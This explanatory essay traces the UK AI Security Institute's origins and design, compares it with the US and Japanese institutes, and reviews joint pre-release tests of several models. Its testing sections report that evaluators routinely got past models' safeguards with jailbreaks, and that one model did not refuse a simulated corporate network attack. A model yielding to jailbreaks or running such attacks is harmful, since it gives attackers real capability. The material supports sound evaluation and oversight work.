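# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce as a model for other national AI safety institutes

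## What did Britain build in 2023, and what could others copy?

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a small technical team that the British government set up in 2023 to test the most advanced AI models for serious risks. In November of that year it became the UK AI Safety Institute, which took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. It was the first AI safety institute, a term for government bodies that study and test advanced AI for such risks, usually without power to regulate it. The United States announced its own in the same week of November 2023, Japan founded one in February 2024, and that May a group of governments agreed in Seoul to link such institutes in an international network. What Britain built changed a good deal within a single year, so judging whether later institutes copied it requires being clear about which version is meant.

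### From adoption to testing

The team became a testing body only later. On 24 April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that learn from huge volumes of data and can then do many different tasks.) In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers named the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce as their inspiration. They wanted "sovereign" British capability and wide adoption, and planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months. They also included safety, largely as a way to persuade businesses and the public to use the technology.

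The taskforce's emphasis shifted over the summer. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, as chair. In the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he already linked the job to a global summit on AI safety that Britain was to host. On 7 September the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, it said the new name reflected the size of the risks from frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

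The government used the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November to make the Taskforce's team permanent, but it split the team's work. The Taskforce sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and under DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) the new institute took over the safety research and testing. The work on finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability stayed with the department's policy staff. Other governments looking at Britain that November therefore saw a much narrower body than the one ministers had announced in April.

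Peter Kyle, then technology secretary in the Labour government, announced the last change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the new name "better reflects the Institute's focus on serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

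### Why a government wanted its own testers

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. For its first published exercise, the British institute tested publicly available models in April 2024 in four areas: cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to act autonomously, and safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the models could supply some knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses, but struggled in other domains. Their safeguards failed against even basic "jailbreaks", which are prompts worded to get round a model's restrictions.

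DSIT defined evaluations as a way to understand a system's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. They do not produce a pass or fail result, and DSIT stated that the institute would not designate any system as "safe". It also conceded that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do. That is a serious concession for a body whose main work is evaluation, and the department deserves credit for including it in the founding paper.

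AI companies were already testing their own models, but Hogarth argued in September 2023 that without a neutral third party they would be "marking their own homework". DSIT added that developers' tests followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results. These are good arguments for independent testing, but they do not show that the tester must be a government. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already assessed OpenAI and Anthropic systems before release, and the Taskforce soon took it on as a partner.

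The case for a state body rests more on secrecy. Testing whether a model gives real help to someone building a weapon requires classified knowledge, and DSIT argued that only governments could run such evaluations for that reason. The government also had so little expertise that it could hardly judge what companies told it, let alone write sensible rules for them. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join.

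### Seven features to look for elsewhere

The design that came out of all this has seven features that one can look for in other countries.

The Taskforce's most obvious feature was its place inside government. It followed the same spending controls and appointment rules as the rest of DSIT, and the department's ministers answered for it in Parliament. But Hogarth reported to the prime minister as well as to the technology secretary, and the director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from the prime minister's private office. The head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ sat on the advisory board. Hogarth called the result "a start-up inside government", and the aim was to gain speed and political weight without giving up accountability. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) suggests a further advantage: companies may open their models more readily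 to a government, for fear of stricter rules if they refuse. That is plausible, though the paper presents it as likely and not as a finding.

The government then filled the team with technical staff from laboratories and universities. By September 2023 it had researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety groups, and Yarin Gal was joining from Oxford as research director while keeping his university post. The Taskforce measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience at the frontier of AI. It counted over 50 years in September, and Hogarth (2023) reported 150 at the end of October. The measure is odd, but it shows that hiring experienced people was the priority. Hogarth thought they were among the hardest people in the world to hire, and he wanted to offer them the computing power and model access they would have had at a company.

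A remit limited to serious risks from advanced AI is harder to define, because the limits have changed. DSIT gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and directed it to focus on the most capable systems. The 2023 remit was still fairly wide, covering risks from weapons and loss of human control to biased outputs, psychological harm and effects on democracy. A country that copied it in early 2024 would have copied this wider version, which the government narrowed when it renamed the institute in 2025. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as reported in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. It also announced a new team, working with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

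Evaluation was the institute's main work from the beginning. DSIT also gave it two other functions, basic safety research and the exchange of information, but much of the research was meant to improve the evaluations, and much of the information was to come from them. In 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source, so other governments can use the software itself as well as copy the institute's design.

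The institute has no regulatory power. DSIT wrote that it "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. This followed from the government's general view of AI law. Hogarth wrote in May 2024 that regulating too early or too broadly could damage innovation in such a fast-moving field, and that Britain had not yet legislated. The institute's tests were meant to provide evidence for any later rules.

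The institute had no legal powers, so it depended on companies to grant access voluntarily, ideally before release. Pre-release testing (official papers call it pre-deployment testing) matters because the developer can still fix a model or hold it back before anyone outside the company uses it. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised the Taskforce deep access in 2023. At Bletchley, 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, and in February 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported in its third progress report that pre-release testing had begun. How much access companies gave in practice is more contentious.

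Finally, Britain gave its testers an international role and tied it to summits. The Taskforce opened the Bletchley meeting with demonstrations, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk there. The institute became the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain also actively promoted its design abroad. Just before the next summit, in Seoul, Hogarth wrote that "we want to build a network of AI Safety Institutes", partly to spread the work and partly to spare companies from dealing with each country separately. DSIT reasoned that the risks cross borders, so a purely national body would be of limited use.

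### The British institute in 2026

The institute has since grown well beyond the 2023 team. In its July annual report, DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had over 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers.

Its budget is harder to state. In 2023 DSIT promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided it was still needed. Araujo and colleagues list "£100 million until 2030" for Britain, which appears to combine that promise with the Taskforce's initial funding. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing and research and for technical standards, but did not publish an annual total (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

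Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke up DSIT within weeks and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The same reorganisation created an "AI Taskforce" to drive overall AI strategy (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Despite its name, it is a different body from the 2023 team.

The institute still has no legal power over developers. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, said it "collaborates with leading AI developers" and recommends ways to reduce risk (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Two months later the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked in the Commons whether the time had come to review "our voluntary approach". She complained, as quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute's pre-release analysis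 had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. One may doubt that an institute with a security remit should have caught this, but even if it had, it could only have advised xAI.

The institute's advice now reaches the top of government. On 30 November 2026, Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee from a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute was "highly uncertain" about this, and added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

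### What would count as influence

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave", which is now the usual name for the early institutes. They define a first-wave institute as a technical government body that focuses on the safety of advanced AI and has no regulatory power. It has three functions: research, mostly practical work on testing and safety; standards, meaning guidelines and protocols that shape how industry and government behave; and cooperation between governments, companies and researchers. Evaluations connect the three, since research produces the tests, standards turn them into common procedures, and cooperation spreads the results. The European Union's AI Office falls outside the group because it regulates a whole market. Araujo and colleagues also left out Canada and Singapore, because too little was known about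 their institutes, and France, which put more weight on innovation.

The definition is useful and covers most of the seven British features, though an institute can meet it without voluntary access or summitry. It is much weaker as evidence that Britain was the model. Araujo and colleagues write that the idea is "typically attributed to the UK" and that the process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all three institutes. But they expressly decline to explain why such institutes emerged, and their account of origins is mainly a chronology. They also chose the three bodies for their similarity, so that similarity is not independent proof that two of them copied the third.

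A shared name and announcement date are the easiest evidence of influence to establish, and the weakest. Two governments that announce an AI safety institute in the same week have probably been talking, but we cannot tell from the timing who persuaded whom, or from the name whether the institutes do the same work.

A shared design is better evidence of British influence, and the seven features can be used to check for one. Still, similar problems produce similar institutions. A government that wants to test unreleased models, and has no law requiring access, has to ask companies for it whether or not Britain did so first. The most useful features to compare are therefore those on which a government had a real choice, such as whether to recruit its own researchers or rely on other people's tests, and whether to build a new team close to the prime minister or put the work in an existing agency.

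The strongest evidence of influence is documented borrowing or help, such as an official crediting the British example, a signed agreement, staff on secondment, or another institute using British software in its tests. These records can also show who helped whom. When both governments were new to the work, the help may not always have come from Britain.

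## Did the British institute shape those of the United States and Japan?

Rishi Sunak announced the British institute in a speech on 26 October 2023, and the Biden administration announced an American one on 1 November. Six days is hardly long enough to design a government body. If the Americans borrowed from Britain, they either took little more than the name or did so earlier, when Britain had only the Frontier AI Taskforce as a model.

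### Eight days in autumn 2023

In his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak promised "the world's first AI Safety Institute" and said that AI companies had given Britain alone privileged access to their models. On the same day, the White House announced in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023) that Vice President Kamala Harris would give a major speech on AI in London the following week, on 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit.

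On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required developers of AI systems that posed serious risks to share their safety test results with the government before release, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US to Launch its Own AI Safety Institute* (2023). It also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a good deal of work, including guidelines for developing AI safely and an initiative on benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities, with a deadline of 270 days, according to the law firm Brownstein's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

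Two members of the administration then announced the institute on 1 November. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the summit that the United States "will create" an institute within NIST and would partner with the British one (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*). Vice President Harris, speaking at the American embassy, said that she and Biden had already established it (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Raimondo was right to use the future tense, since the institute had no director until February 2024. Britain formally launched its institute on 2 November.

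Stickings (2023), in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, wrote that Washington was "imitating" Sunak's move of the week before. The timing makes that a natural reading, but a British official gave a different account the next day. According to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), the official said that the Americans had told Britain of their plans months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit.

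The official was anonymous, and both governments wanted to play down any friction, but other evidence also points to coordination. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the US Department of Commerce said the new institute would "align and coordinate" its work with the British one. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed a partnership with the American institute as already agreed, and included a statement from Raimondo that the two would work "in lockstep". Such agreements usually take time, so talks had probably begun before the announcement.

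American officials could have coordinated with Britain and still borrowed from the Taskforce. It had been hiring and negotiating with AI companies since the summer, so officials who made their plans "months" before November could have had it in mind, though they did not say so in any of their announcements.

Britain and the United States were also rivals, mostly over who would lead. According to White House notes to reporters, which Bilbassy-Charters (2023) circulated in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI". She offered American domestic policy as a model for the world and argued that AI safety had to cover present harms, such as wrongful imprisonment after a faulty facial-recognition match, as well as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Anand Menon, who runs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United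 States had "definitely cut across the summit".

Sunak's own account also shifted. On 26 October he presented the institute as a British first. By 2 November, in his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said he had decided "along with Vice President Kamala Harris" that both governments would set up institutes. Harris had mentioned neither a joint decision nor the British institute. The most likely reading of these documents is that the two governments coordinated their timing and competed somewhat for the credit, but the documents don't show who had the idea first.

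### An institute inside a standards agency

The American institute also had origins independent of Britain. In January 2023, three months before British ministers announced their taskforce, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on how organisations should identify and manage the risks of AI. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) stated that the institute would "operationalize" this framework through guidelines, tools, benchmarks and evaluations. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on matters such as watermarking and algorithmic discrimination. The fact sheet mentions the British institute once, as a "planned" body with which the Americans would share information.

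The American institute's design reflects this background. Britain had built a new unit in a ministry, but the United States put its institute in NIST, an agency more than a century old, and gave it a consortium of outside organisations, one of NIST's customary tools. By July 2024 the consortium had 280 members from companies, universities and civil society. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview held that month at the Washington think tank, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, called it unusual for one government body to combine testing, guidance and research. She attributed the combination to NIST's long history as a scientific agency and did not credit Britain.

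The American institute had far less money than the British one. Araujo and colleagues list $10 million for the American institute in 2024–25, against a multi-year figure of £100 million for Britain. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, offered a fairer comparison: he understood the British budget to be about £50 million a year, or $65 million, more than six times the American figure. Congress never authorised or funded the American institute. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who worked there from April 2024 to January 2025, said it was funded with "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget (*The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, 2025). He thought one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because he was on loan from Stanford. In October 2024 the institute had around a dozen staff.

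With so few staff, the US institute issued guidance before it tested models. When Kelly spoke in July 2024, it had just published draft advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models, with seven objectives and 21 practices, but had not yet started pre-release tests. The British institute had reported that February that it had begun such tests.

The United States also legally required developers to report to the government, which Britain did not. Under the executive order, companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the models and their safety tests. A different part of the Commerce Department administered this rule and had not settled the details by July 2024. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, according to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* in the legal database Counsel Stack.

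The two institutes still had a lot in common. Neither could regulate, and both focused on frontier models and relied on companies for access to them. Kelly came from the White House, much as the Taskforce's director had come from the prime minister's private office, and she too described her institute as a start-up inside government. She had also hired a prominent technical researcher, Paul Christiano, as head of safety. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers.

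Reich gives an explanation other than British influence for the most important of these features. He said the White House negotiated voluntary commitments in 2023 under which the leading companies would open their newest models to testing before release. The government then needed someone to run the tests, which he described as the institute's main purpose. Reich joined later and had no direct view of the negotiations, so his account of them is second-hand. But it is plausible, since both governments needed access to unreleased models from mostly the same few companies.

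The best evidence of borrowing dates from after the American institute was founded. Kelly, its director, told CSIS that the institute had been able to "leverage" British work on evaluation suites, much of which Britain had published through Inspect, its testing software. This shows that Britain helped the American institute do its job, but not that it inspired the institute's creation.

### Closer in practice after the renaming

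In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), four months after Britain dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. In practice, the American institute's work expanded beyond standards, despite what the new name suggests.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release and to carry out research on AI security. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* gives the main terms:

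- Developers often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model is capable of.
- Evaluators from other parts of government can take part.
- The agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced unreleased models.

This is much closer to what Britain set out to do in 2023 than to a programme of guidelines. Microsoft now argues for a state tester in both countries, on grounds much like DSIT's original ones. It announced its agreements with CAISI and the British institute together, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, and wrote that the two institutes and the agencies they work with have national security expertise that companies lack.

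The American and British institutes still differ in some ways. Microsoft is to develop shared methods and datasets with CAISI for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, which is typical of NIST's work. It will study dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations with the British institute. CAISI's agreements are also supposed to inform the government about international competition in AI, and it renegotiated its earlier partnerships with companies to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Its resources are still in dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the government lacks the capacity to deal with extreme risks from frontier AI, and proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing.

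American practice moved towards the British, but not necessarily because of British influence. Reich recalled that under Biden the American institute was already testing mainly for national security risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In March 2025 he hoped that this narrow focus would make it as useful to Trump as it had been to Biden. A security-minded administration had its own reasons to keep the testers and give them classified work.

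### Japan: a British summit and an American framework

The Japanese government welcomed the British institute on the day of its launch and praised Britain's leadership in holding the summit. In December 2023 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced that Japan would have its own institute, which opened on 14 February 2024.

Japan had a separate reason to act. During its 2023 G7 presidency it had begun the Hiroshima AI Process, talks that produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI in October, just before Bletchley. The G7 agreed a fuller policy framework in December, the month of Kishida's announcement. The institute's introductory slides, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, list both the Hiroshima process and the British summit as background. A later presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) also places its founding after both, and calls it the third such institute, "following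 UK and US". Japanese officials evidently saw the summit as part of their institute's history, though these timelines don't establish how much it influenced the decision to create one.

Japan's institute is very different from the British one. It sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry (METI) and the Digital Agency. METI's announcement, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), gave it the job of examining standards and methods for evaluating AI safety, and of working with institutes abroad, including the American and British ones. According to the 2024 slides, "AISI is not an R&D organization," whereas research was one of the British institute's three functions.

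A council led by the Cabinet Office sets policy for the Japanese institute. Ten ministries and agencies and five other public organisations took part at first, and the ten had grown to 12 by August 2025. The institute had about 30 people in January 2025, including part-timers. Many of its staff are on loan from government and private companies. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, a former IBM researcher, is also a senior data officer at the insurance group Sompo.

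Japan's institute turned mostly to the United States for content. In April 2024 it published its first "crosswalk", which matched the terms and concepts of Japan's AI guidelines for business with those of the NIST framework. It then translated the framework into Japanese, checked its interpretation with the American government, and published a second crosswalk in September. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) dates the start of the crosswalk to January 2024, a month before the institute existed, so Japanese officials were already aligning their rules with NIST's while they were setting the institute up.

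The institute then drew on the crosswalk for two guides, published in September 2024, that advise organisations developing or providing AI on how to do their own testing. One sets out what to consider when evaluating an AI system, and the other explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The status report also defines AI safety broadly, to include fairness, privacy and transparency, whereas Britain had directed its institute to focus on the most capable models.

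In 2025 Japan's institute moved further towards the everyday use of AI. It set up working groups, drawn mainly from the private sector, on subjects such as healthcare, robotics and data quality. It also published a guidebook on data quality and added a sixth team, for AI "utilization". This work is useful to Japanese businesses that want to know how to adopt AI safely, but it has little to do with finding out what the next frontier model can do.

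The Japanese institute has openly described the drawbacks of its structure. In the status report, it complained of a shortage of AI experts, due partly to the terms on which the state can employ them. It also wrote that the many agencies involved, each with its own rules on information, made it hard to be "flexible and agile". Britain had tried to avoid much the same problems by building one team in one ministry. The report notes that Britain did this to unify decisions on policy and technology. The Japanese institute therefore understood the main advantage of the British design by early 2025 at the latest, but Japan kept its own structure.

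### How heavy was the influence?

Araujo and colleagues cite no source for their judgement that the British process "heavily influenced" all three institutes. They are referring to a political process that ended in a summit, and an institute can exist because of such a process but take its design from elsewhere.

Kishida announced Japan's institute within two months of Britain's Bletchley summit. It took the same English name as the British and American institutes, and its presentations mention Bletchley. It is hard to believe that Japan would have founded an "AI Safety Institute" in February 2024 if Britain had not held the summit. But Britain did not heavily shape what the institute does, since its methods draw on NIST and its structure is Japanese.

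The case for British influence is weaker for the United States. Without Bletchley, NIST would still have had its framework, the tasks in the executive order and a set of company promises that needed testing. The summit gave the administration a date and a venue for announcing its institute, and probably the institute's name. The public announcements do not cite the Taskforce as a model, and the practical help that Kelly acknowledged came only once both institutes were at work. A memo from an American official in the summer of 2023 that cited the Taskforce as a model would strengthen the case considerably.

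## What did the 2024 UK–US memorandum promise, and what testing followed?

Michelle Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed the memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. The American institute had then had a director for less than two months. The British government published the main terms the next day in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). In it, the two institutes say that they "intend to":

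- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model
- work together on technical research into AI safety
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across all their work, within the limits of national law and of contracts

The governments also meant to build similar partnerships with other countries, and to work with them on international standards for testing frontier models.

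These are all statements of intent, and the only one that specifies a quantity is the promise of one joint test. Neither institute gained a right of access to any model, since the models belonged to companies that were not parties to the agreement. The promised test was of a public model, which required no special access. The reference to contracts matters because a company that shows a model to one institute in confidence can forbid it to share its findings with the other.

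Donelan told MPs on 16 April that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The institutes have since run several joint tests, so they have clearly kept their promise to run one. They have also worked with other countries, starting with a Singapore exercise in autumn 2024 in which they shared code and test logs. The joint research is hard to separate from the testing because much of it was about how to test. The promise to "explore" staff exchanges committed the institutes to little, since one meeting could have fulfilled it. The promise of a shared approach to evaluations was the most ambitious, and the institutes have kept it only in part.

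### Two teams test Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first published joint test of an unreleased model went further than the memorandum required. In autumn 2024 Anthropic gave both institutes an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before releasing it on 22 October. The institutes told Anthropic what they had found before the release, and published a summary on 19 November, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. (The abbreviations stand for the American and British institutes.)

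The UK and US institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development. They compared it with the previous version and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. In many tests the model worked as an agent, meaning it could take a series of actions with software tools. The testers' program sent it a task and a list of tools, ran each command it proposed inside a sealed virtual computer, and sent back the result. This continued until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

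The two teams ran what they called "separate but complementary" tests. In cybersecurity, the American team used 40 public challenges from competitions in which people break into deliberately vulnerable systems. The new Claude model solved 13 of them (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of which it or its partners had developed privately, and sorted them by difficulty. At the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", the new model solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 29%.

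Chance alone could explain this. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI estimate the uncertainty of each score from how much results vary between tasks. For a score of 32.5% on 40 tasks that are either solved or not, their formula gives a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a gap of one task is no evidence that either model was better. The British gap of seven points at a single level is larger in percentage terms, but it amounts to three tasks at most because the whole suite has only 47 challenges.

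The tests also measured different things. The American figure is an average over challenges of very different difficulty, while the British one covers a single difficulty level. The British suite included attacking networks and planning whole operations, whereas the American challenges were mostly about finding and exploiting individual weaknesses. A model can be good at one kind of task and mediocre at the other. The "best comparison model" also may not have been the same model in both tests.

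The institutes had also tuned their agents to work especially well with the two versions of Claude, because a badly designed agent might have hidden any dangerous abilities that were new to the latest Claude. But the technical report acknowledges that this tuning could create arbitrary differences, particularly small ones, between models.

To compare their results properly, the two teams would have had to agree beforehand to test the same version of the model on the same tasks, with the same tools, prompts, number of attempts and scoring rules. But private tasks are useful because the answers can't have been in a model's training data, and two different suites cover more than one suite would. Adding a small common set of tasks to each team's own would have kept most of that benefit and shown whether the teams were measuring in the same way.

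The separate tests agreed where the effects were large. The American team tried publicly known jailbreaks and got past the model's safeguards in most cases. The British team used both public and private jailbreaks and could also routinely get past the safeguards. Because the two teams used different methods, their agreement is better evidence than a repeated result from one team would be.

The new Claude also scored higher in both teams' tests of software and AI development, though the teams again used different tasks. In the American test, agents had to improve machine-learning models, and the new Claude achieved on average 57% of the best human improvement, against 48% for the best comparison model. The British team found only a slight lead in software engineering (66% against 64%) but a larger one in general reasoning (47% against 35%).

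The two institutes' biology results can't be compared publicly because the British institute withheld its findings. The American institute found that the model performed well below human experts on most of its multiple-choice research questions. When the testers gave the model specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. This suggests that testing a model without the tools a real user would have can understate its abilities.

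### What the Llama pilot showed about method

In the same autumn, the two institutes ran a second exercise with Singapore's institute as a pilot for the new international network of institutes. They wanted to find out whether three governments could run the same test and get the same results. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, so the exercise also fulfilled the memorandum's promise to test a publicly accessible model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a "proof-of-concept". The teams used three public benchmarks and acknowledged that models had probably already mastered the two main ones, which cover school mathematics and reading comprehension.

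The three teams initially got different scores on the mathematics benchmark, although they all showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test, even though the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The teams met weekly, exchanged code and logs, and traced the gap to two settings: how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and how much text the model could produce. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

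On the reading benchmark, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team spent more time on its instructions and asked the model to reason first. The model scored 82.7 for the American team, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. The score combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. The American and British scores differed by more than nine points on the same model and the same public dataset. That difference is larger than either gap between Claude and its best rival in the cyber tests.

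The teams sensibly suggested registering experiment designs in advance, agreeing on how to report negative results, and giving a range of scores for different prompts instead of a single figure. For anyone hoping for a common international test, this modest pilot is probably more informative than the better-known test of Claude.

### OpenAI's o1 and a second disagreement

In December 2024 the two institutes published another joint test, this time of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They tested its abilities in biology, cyber-attacks and software development, but did not test its safeguards. As before, each institute ran its own tests. Both teams had to adapt their agents because the version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a better-optimised version might score higher.

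The cyber results again pointed in different directions, this time with the new model ahead in the American test:

| Model tested | Test | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | American, 40 challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | British, apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | American, 40 challenges | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | British, technical non-expert level | 79% | 90% |
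| o1 | British, apprentice level | 46% | 46% |

For o1, both teams counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. On that measure, the American team found that o1 solved four more challenges than the next-best model, a lead of ten percentage points. When the team averaged over single attempts instead, the lead fell to five points.

The report on o1 also has some of the best evidence of British influence on American testing. The American team rebuilt its public challenges to run on agents based on Inspect, the British institute's open-source software, and used a British classification of cyber skills to describe what those challenges measured. It also drew on American specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, who read records of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. By the end of 2024 the two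 institutes shared some tools and vocabulary but still had separate tests.

### From separate results to a single assessment

Much of the later work was on safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of how the British institute and its American counterpart, by then renamed CAISI, were helping them find and fix weaknesses in their systems. The companies gave the British testers unpublished details of their safeguards and internal tools, according to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. This is much more access than testers need to question a model, and the companies still gave it voluntarily. They also benefit, because experts attack their products before criminals try to. But the participants wrote these accounts themselves, so they are weak evidence of how much the work reduced risk.

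The institutes published their most integrated assessment in July 2026. It covered Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July and planned to let anyone download by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the release, gave one set of joint results instead of separate British and American scores.

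The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a known vulnerability, must turn it into a working attack, and earns credit for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest openly downloadable model for cyber tasks. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

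The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

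The institutes noted several limits to these results. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route from start to finish. Because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers could run only some of their evaluations, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show what ordinary users could get from the models.

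This is the closest the two institutes have come in public to the shared approach of 2024, though neither government was likely to object to a published assessment of a Chinese model. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported, citing unnamed sources, that in June the Trump administration had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented a new executive order. Either the pause was short or it did not cover work like this.

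### Who decides what the British institute may test?

In April 2024, the month of the memorandum, Politico reported that leading companies were withholding their models from the British institute despite their promises at Bletchley. The institute denied it. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right, because the results the institute published that spring came from models already on the market. The joint reports later showed that Anthropic and OpenAI had each provided at least one model for a short time before release, but they don't show whether companies were withholding models in April.

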